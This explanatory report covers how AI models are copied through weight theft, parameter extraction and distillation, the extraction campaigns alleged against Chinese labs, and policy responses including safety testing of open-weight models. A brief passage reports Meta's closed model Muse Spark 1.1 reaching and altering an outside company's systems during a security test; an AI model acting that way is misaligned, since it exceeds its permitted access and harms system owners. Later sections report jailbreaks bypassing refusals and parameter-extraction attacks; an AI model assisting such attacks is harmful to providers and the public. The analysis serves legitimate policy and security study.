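# Protecting AI models from extraction without restricting open-weight models

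## Closed models, open weights and the ways a model can be copied

Some companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others, such as the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish a model as a file that anyone can download. In 2026, companies that sell access reported that competitors were copying their models' abilities on a large scale, and officials and lawmakers in Washington began drafting measures to stop the copying. Some of those measures would also burden people who build, publish or use downloadable models, even if they have copied nothing. People disagree about how far the protection should go, and much of the disagreement is about what "copying" a model means.

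### Weights and who holds them

A language model takes in text and calculates what should come next, using a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less arbitrary, and training adjusts them over many examples until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report that the weights encode what a model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security and once sat on OpenAI's board, said in her 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the weights file for today's leading models probably takes up several terabytes.

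A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps secret. Customers use it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the hosted model and receive outputs. For example, a hospital that builds a letter-summarising tool on a closed model sends each letter to the provider's servers and receives a summary, but never holds the model itself. The provider can monitor this traffic, refuse a request or close the account.

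Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the hospital could run the model on its own machines without any letter leaving the building. It could also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on its own material, with far less computing power and expertise than a new model would take. But the developer can no longer see what people do with the model or cut anyone off, a drawback that the NTIA report weighs against these benefits. People with bad intentions can train away the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with serious harm, then pass the altered version on. The developer also cannot undo the release, because others can go on copying published weights indefinitely, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out.

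These models are close behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was about six. The real lag could be longer, because closed developers may have reached those scores earlier with models they had not released.

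People often call open-weight models "open source", but they usually don't meet the definition of open-source AI published by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The AI definition requires a developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must also let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

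A downloadable model can fail this test because of its contents or its licence. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) classes DeepSeek's models as open-weight even though they carry the very permissive MIT licence. He reserves "open source" for releases that include training data and code, such as the OLMo models he helped build at the research institute Ai2. Kimi K3 also has a stricter licence, which requires larger companies that sell access to it to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two groups, since much of their training data is public but some is withheld.

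People who only want to run or adapt a model need only the weights, but the distinction matters to anyone who wants to check what went into it. It also matters to legislators, because an exemption for "open-source" models in the Initiative's sense would exclude DeepSeek and Kimi, along with much of what people now download.

### Three ways to copy a model

In weight theft, someone copies the weight file, either by breaking into the developer's network or with the help of an insider who has access. The thief then has the model itself and can run it without supervision or alter it at will. In Toner's account, the thief gets all this without the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, pointed out that the thief needs little more than computing power to run the model and knowledge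 of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Model weights sit in a file that a company can guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which resides in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads and is much harder to protect. A rival who hires away an engineer may learn a great deal without copying any model.

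Parameter extraction means working out some of a model's weights from its answers to queries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary API access to recover the final layer of two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They had OpenAI's approval and deleted the data afterwards. The final layer is a small part of a model and is not enough to run it, but it reveals the model's width, a rough guide to its overall size. The attack worked because the API returned enough numerical detail to calculate the layer. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

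Distillation means training one model on the outputs or judgements of another. Typically a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model (the "teacher") and trains a second model (the "student") on the prompts and answers. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at problems, and the student is then trained to produce the kinds of answers that scored well. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, describes both uses and stresses that the distiller never sees the teacher's weights or source code.

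The distiller ends up with a different model, with its own weights, that has improved at whatever the prompts covered. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. How much it helps remains contested. Distillation does not involve a break-in. The requests arrive through the same channel as any customer's, and the wrongdoing, if there is any, usually lies in how the distiller obtained access. Providers worry most about extraction campaigns, which use large, coordinated querying through false or resold accounts to gather training material for another model.

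The field's terminology is inconsistent. Security researchers tend to use "model extraction" for both extracting parameters and copying behaviour, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) does before separating them. A US House bill of April 2026 against extraction is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Sokhansanj objects to calling distillation "theft", and he is right on the narrow point of what changes hands, because the distiller obtains the model's answers but not its weight file.

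### One technique, several kinds of user

Distillation means training a small model on a larger model's answers. For example, an online shop that receives thousands of customer emails a day might want software to sort them into refunds, late parcels and complaints. A large model does this well, but it is slow and expensive for such a routine job. The shop can have the large model sort 50,000 old emails, then train a small model on its answers until the small model sorts nearly as well for a fraction of the price.

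Whether anyone should object to distillation depends on who is doing it. A developer may distil its own large model to make a cheaper product to sell to shops; Toner notes that Google makes its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models in this way. A shop may also do the distilling, using a tool the model's provider offers for the purpose. According to Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Google Cloud and OpenAI both give customers an official way to distil their models. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, also treats distillation from an openly released model as authorised where the licence permits it.

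A rival laboratory that the provider refuses to serve could use the same training step as the shop, with hard programming problems in place of the emails, after buying access through thousands of accounts under false names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges roughly this of three Chinese companies. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks on AI, distinguishes extraction from ordinary distillation by "intent and legitimacy", and neither is visible in the training code.

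Many real cases fall in between. A university group might pay for an account in its own name, collect answers, train a general-purpose assistant on them and publish the weights. This would deceive nobody, but providers' terms of service (the contracts their users accept) generally forbid using outputs to build competing models, and it is unclear whether a free research model competes. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert called this a grey area in which providers had largely not enforced their terms. He says that Ai2's OLMo models draw on a mix of open and closed teachers, and he quotes Elon Musk answering "Partly" in court when asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

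A rule against breaking into servers does not burden open-weight developers, and RAND observed that there is no point in guarding copies of a model once its developer has published it. Restricting distillation would affect open-weight developers because they rely on it constantly. The companies Anthropic accused, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, also publish open-weight models that people elsewhere build on. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights. Action against a company that copies models can therefore also affect users of its own models, such as a university in Ohio that downloaded one.

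### Who has a stake

Closed providers want to keep competitors from getting cheaply what they paid heavily to develop. They also make a safety argument, which comes first in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). Open developers need to know that they may train on other models' outputs and publish the result. Business customers want cheap models they can adapt, and Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has asked lawmakers to preserve access to open weights. Security officials fear that foreign armies and surveillance systems will use copied abilities. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes a White House memorandum on "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. Regulators and standards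 agencies would have to write workable rules to address that fear, and a bipartisan bill described by Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* would rely on the National Institute of Standards and Technology for guidance. Academic researchers could lose the models they experiment on, and Lambert estimates that widely adopted replacements would take at least six months to build.

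### Four things a restriction can fall on

A measure against copying can target the deception, the training technique, the finished model, or the people who use that model. Measures aimed further down this list generally affect more open-weight work.

Sokhansanj argues that the law should prohibit only the deception. The offence would then be using a false identity, misrepresenting credentials or trying to regain access after a provider has closed an account. Of the characters above, only the rival laboratory would be at legal risk. Enforcement may still affect others, since Toner warns that tools for catching distillers are likely to flag legitimate customers too.

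A rule on the technique would treat training on another model's outputs as wrong in itself, for instance by classing distillation as theft of a trade secret or by giving providers property rights in what their models write. It would cover the university group even though the group used an honest account. It could also raise questions that nobody knows how to answer, such as whether the final model in Lambert's example is distilled from GPT. In that example, a developer uses a GPT model to make training data for a small document-reading model, uses the small model to clean a mass of documents, and then trains a third model from scratch on those documents.

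Other measures apply to the finished model because of where it came from or what it can do. Senate negotiators have discussed letting Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Such a power would address dangerous abilities more than copying, and it could stop the release of a model whose developers had never distilled anything. It would come late for weights already in circulation. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and argues that export controls can still work only at certain chokepoints.

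Finally, a government can target users by forbidding its agencies to buy products built on certain models, or by putting pressure on private companies that use them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that the American measures in October 2026 included procurement bans. Chinese open-weight companies were not on the Entity List at that point. This is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, which it usually refuses. If the online shop had downloaded a Chinese model to sort its emails instead of using distillation, a measure on users could affect it, even though it had never queried the closed model that somebody else copied. Lambert doesn't expect any bill to ban open models outright. He worries more about legal risk and paperwork that small contributors cannot handle.

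The order is rough, because the breadth of a rule matters as well as its target. For example, a purchasing ban confined to one ministry would disrupt less open-weight work than a broad ban on distillation.

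## The case for strong action against extraction campaigns

The case for strong action began with what providers found in their own traffic. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that outsiders were distilling their models without permission. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

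### What the providers reported

Google described one campaign of about 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its model Claude in China, but it alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, the companies used resellers, which spread requests over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

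MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly to collect examples of Claude writing software over many steps and using other programs as tools. Anthropic traced the traffic through the technical data attached to each request and signs of shared infrastructure, then compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

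Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts of different kinds. It targeted Claude's abilities in coding, data analysis, image understanding and operating a computer. Later it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. The request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

DeepSeek made only about 150,000 exchanges, but some had more specialised purposes. It had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, for use in training. It also asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. Anthropic connected the accounts through matching traffic patterns and shared payment methods, and used request data to identify particular researchers. None of the three companies had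 replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

In a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of extracting Claude's responses, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

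Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extended the accusations to seven laboratories. Its count for Alibaba covers part of the same period as the letter's, so adding the two could count some activity twice.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
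| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to intensity. DeepSeek's daily rate in July was more than three times Moonshot's average. The exchanges also served different purposes. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already captured. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company to collect such conversations. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude,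 showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training.

These are large numbers, but one well-known comparison overstates them. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in the February report came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. CNAS says each laboratory's share would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. An equal split would give each laboratory only about 8 to 21 times that amount, and the split was far from equal. DeepSeek made about 1% of the exchanges, so if they were of average length, it got less than four billion tokens, below the R1 figure. The comparison is much more accurate for MiniMax.

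### Checking the attributions

Anthropic released counts, example prompts and a description of the clues it followed. Outsiders cannot repeat the attribution from this material because they would need the account records and traffic logs, which also contain other customers' data. Anthropic says that it has "high confidence" in the attributions and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms.

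In September 2026, three US agencies made similar accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory. The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. They said the campaigns had gone on since at least late 2024 and had also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. These agencies have sources that no company has, but Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory may not be fully independent.

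Some evidence comes from China itself. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train domestic ones. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". All this makes it hard to doubt that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale. It is harder to tie a particular finished model to a particular teacher, as a dispute in July showed.

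### The accusation about Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, in blind tests of front-end coding. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a provider recognise its model's output. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". According to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he also said Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch between ways of accessing American models to avoid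 detection.

Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, joked in reply that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, a Guinness record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a translation published by Toner's Georgetown centre, CSET (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some drew attention to K3's technical innovations.

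Xia's dates are not conclusive. eWeek mentions in passing that Fable 5 "was restricted" on 12 June, so some people had probably used it before 1 July. A developer can also add distilled answers in a late round of fine-tuning, after most of the training is done.

Anthropic's September publication casts more doubt on the White House's version. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the only attempt to extract Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned. The campaigns it attributes to Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, targeted the Opus models. This doesn't disprove what Kratsios said, because Anthropic presents its cases as examples and the government may know more. Still, if a laboratory had extracted Fable to build a model that rivalled it, that would have been a very notable example, and Anthropic was in the best position to see it.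 On the public evidence, the accusation that Moonshot trained on Claude Opus is much better supported than the accusation that it trained K3 on Fable.

### Who pays for the first model

The economic argument for action starts with the cost of developing a leading model. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. A distiller can acquire some of the resulting abilities for a fraction of that, then undercut the original developer's prices or give the weights away. If investors expect this, they will put less money into the next model, so governments should stop distillers to sustain that investment.

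How much a developer loses to extraction depends on how long it stays ahead. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. If he is right, distillation has halved the time American companies have to sell something their Chinese rivals can't match. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" for facilitating distillation.

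The premise about investors is a forecast, and IAPS says only that distillation "could" weaken incentives. A customer who distils Claude under its own name, at the normal price, also free-rides just as much as one who uses false accounts. Taken alone, the argument would therefore support a rule against distillation itself, which its main proponents don't want. Anthropic describes distillation as a legitimate and widely used method, and Kratsios wrote that it plays "a vital role" in open innovation when people use it to make smaller, more efficient models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). To justify restricting only covert campaigns, the proponents need to argue as well that the copying is wrong because it involves deceiving a provider or getting round its controls.

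### Getting round the chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China so that Chinese developers have less computing power for training. A Chinese developer that distils an American model can make up part of the shortage, because the American provider's machines produce the answers it trains on. CNAS adds that other Chinese developers can then freely distil from the resulting model. If the controls are meant to preserve an American lead, Washington should close this route too.

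Anthropic also argues that the extraction campaigns are a reason to keep chip controls. Sceptics cite strong Chinese models as evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic replies that those models depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American ones, and that distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips. These claims are compatible, since distillation could save a great deal of computing and still need a lot. But they also make the controls hard to judge from results, because slow Chinese progress would suggest that the controls work, and someone could always attribute fast progress to distillation.

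CNAS admits that nobody can measure precisely how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. A direct test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require material that outside analysts don't have. American agencies nevertheless describe distillation as the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Ryan Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions, thinks that stopping it would slow Chinese progress without ending it. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), he credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts.

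### Military users and missing safeguards

The security argument is that extraction could give a foreign army, or anyone else, dangerous abilities that an American company had tried to keep from them. Chinese laboratories improve their models with the outputs of American models, and the Chinese military and police use those laboratories' models. Anthropic argues that the American models' safeguards do not transfer to the copies, and that if a laboratory publishes the weights, the abilities spread beyond any government's control.

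There is good evidence that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are interested in DeepSeek's models. An analysis of over 9,000 PLA requests for proposals, cited by IAPS, found that the PLA was seeking AI for its operations, including DeepSeek's models. CNAS reports that the unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. This evidence shows that the PLA uses DeepSeek, but not how much of what it values in the models came from Claude or GPT.

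Two cases in Anthropic's September publication are more direct. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu set out to collect the cyber skills of American models. It tried Fable first, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to another American company's top model, using Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. So at least one laboratory deliberately sought a dangerous ability. In the other case, a user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the PLA asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude. Because the help came from Claude itself and not from a copied model, blocking resold access would have prevented it without any rule on distillation or open weights.

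### What CNAS and IAPS want government to do

CNAS would limit government action to large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, carried out for a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. This would exclude both an American rival and a university that distils a model under its own name.

CNAS first proposes ways to improve detection. A distiller can divide its requests among OpenAI's API, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, so that each company sees only a fragment. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share warning signs, such as network origins and account patterns, without breaking antitrust or communications privacy law. Companies would then exchange digital fingerprints of suspicious requests through a common forum, much as internet platforms do with terrorist material. The Frontier Model Forum could host the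 exchange, though xAI was not a member when CNAS wrote its proposals. The NSA would help companies identify who is behind the accounts, and a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would advise smaller developers.

CNAS would then punish the resellers, starting by adding them to the Entity List. But the Commerce Department doesn't currently apply its export rules to API access, so a listing might not stop an American provider from serving a listed company. CNAS therefore also proposes an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency. At first the order would cut the resellers off from the US financial system and bar American companies from providing AI services to the Chinese developers involved. If those developers continued, they would also face full blocking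 sanctions. CNAS also wants Congress to pass two bills to give these powers a firmer legal basis. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved one of them, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, in April 2026.

IAPS would move against the laboratories sooner. It reasons that they presumably knew they were breaking the providers' terms and went ahead because the expected penalty was trivial. It asks the government to consider putting them on the Entity List and to assess sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. This law requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners involved in significant trade-secret theft that threatens national security or economic stability. IAPS acknowledges that treating a model's extracted capabilities as a trade secret would be a new interpretation of the law. It also proposes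 that NIST explore minimum defence standards for the smaller providers and cloud platforms.

Most of these measures govern access to closed models and would hardly affect someone who publishes or downloads open weights. Blocking sanctions on the laboratories are an exception because, as CNAS notes, the big American cloud companies host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Sanctions on those developers could create legal risk for the hosts and for businesses that rely on the models, even if neither has distilled anything.

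### The providers' own interest

The companies that supply most of the evidence of extraction would also benefit from strong action against it, which would weaken some of their cheapest competitors. Sacks warned in July of "companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning companies trying to shape the rules in their own favor. He was talking about AI controls in general. He had also accused DeepSeek of distillation, so doubting the companies' proposals doesn't require rejecting their accusations.

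CNAS points out that developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent distillation and can see nearly everything that passes through their own APIs. On this view, developers' commercial interest explains why they look so hard for distillation but doesn't make their findings false. CNAS also argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't helping them. IAPS accepts that people disagree about how serious the threat is, but considers the campaigns large-scale theft regardless of what they have achieved so far and wants the government to act as a precaution.

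The argument about strategic error proves little, because a laboratory could sensibly use distillation for a modest gain if it costs as little as IAPS says. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* pointed out in October that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The case for measures against false accounts and stolen credentials barely depends on that role, because using them is wrong however much the user learns. But sanctions that also affected a laboratory's open-weight models would harm those models' users, and that harm would have to be weighed against a benefit of unknown size. Fedasiuk wants Washington to punish "industrial-scale fraud" and leave distillation itself alone.

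## The case for testing or limiting the most capable open-weight models

The safety argument concerns what people could do with a model's abilities once anyone can download it. It is separate from the argument against extraction campaigns, which concerns how the developer obtained those abilities. If a laboratory trained a model entirely on its own data, it would have taken nothing from anyone, but publishing the weights could still be disastrous if the model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The online shop's email sorter would endanger nobody, even if the shop had used a false account to build it.

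### Why publishing the weights matters

The safety argument begins with the fact that developers give up control of a model when they publish its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the remaining protections, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, are often easy to reverse. An open developer therefore has to judge the model's capabilities correctly before release, whereas a closed provider that underestimates its model's capabilities can recover from the mistake afterward.

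Some open-weight developers accept this reasoning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety group Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu (Z.ai), recommends treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. It says developers should judge an open model by the highest level of ability a well-equipped team could reach by training it further.

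The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers publish the weights of green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and hold back red ones. Its example of a staged release is Zhipu's own GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to API customers, and later to the public as weights. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had collected cyber skills from American models for GLM-5.3. If both accounts are accurate, Zhipu copied abilities without permission and then took precautions before publishing the weights.

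AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In 2025, the lag was six to ten months. A shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare, with help from the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

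### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 27 July 2026 statement published by Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. At the time, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Anthropic had not signed an open letter in which many technology companies defended open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei was rejecting accusations that Anthropic wanted to shield its closed models from competition.

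Amodei described two fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks whether a model's weights are open is irrelevant to this fear, since the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret for the Chinese army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, but argues that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

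He then supported three measures:

- The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smuggling. Amodei considers this the most direct answer to his first fear.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets China build better models than its chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

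Only the third measure rests mainly on the safety argument. The second is about national power, so someone could reject it and still support the third. Amodei leaves open whether open models are riskier and writes that testing should settle the question. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might make open models safer. He says testing would have to be global to work, including in China, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

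The July statement doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, but Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, does. He proposed that qualified outsiders test models above a certain amount of training computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Reversing a closed model's release means switching off access. Reversing an open model's release can have very little effect, so nearly all the protection has to come from the decision before release.

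Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Sacks objected that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. The complaint has some force for small teams. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya agrees in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that a large laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source group. The firm thinks an exemption below a capability threshold is the right answer, but says AI laboratories should not set the threshold alone.

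### Outlawing models that fail

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, says more about enforcement in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). Like Amodei, he opposes banning open models as a class, but he wants the law to prohibit any model that has failed its assessment, including one whose weights are already public. The government would enforce the ban through sites where people download weights, such as Hugging Face, and through the cloud companies that rent out computers to run the models.

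MacCarthy argues that banning a dangerous model would keep most people from using it. To the usual objection that criminals would get the weights anyway, he answers that governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people still obtain them. The size of a model like Kimi K3 supports his argument. It has 2.8 trillion weights, so even a copy compressed to half a byte per weight takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can run. Someone who wanted to use it would normally need specialised servers, many of which belong to companies within reach of American law. The approach would work much less well for small models, or for users of a Chinese cloud. MacCarthy concedes the second problem and proposes an agreement with China.

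On 4 August, the Trump administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). MacCarthy thinks this exemption makes no sense, and gives Meta as an example. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta planned to publish the next version's weights, so that version would have faced less scrutiny than the closed one.

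*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) instead calls for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. This could give careful users a better choice, but someone planning an attack could still download a less safe model.

### What tests of Chinese open models found

The US government tests some open models after they are released. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found that it was about eight months behind the best American models, although DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for those. The assessment measured ability, not safeguards, but it is a good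 reason not to rely on developers' own results.

The safety research group FAR.AI tested the same model's safeguards in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). It found that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that simple ways of getting round the refusals worked 98 to 100% of the time. FAR.AI reached the model through DeepSeek's API, so this weakness did not depend on having the weights. Publishing the weights makes the weakness permanent, because DeepSeek can repair the model on its own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded.

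CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined the model's safeguards in more detail. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when the testers used known tricks to get round its refusals. But it never refused when they had it work step by step on ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The model's refusal training was intact in all these tests, so the results set only a lower limit on how easily people could misuse it.

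In July, before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

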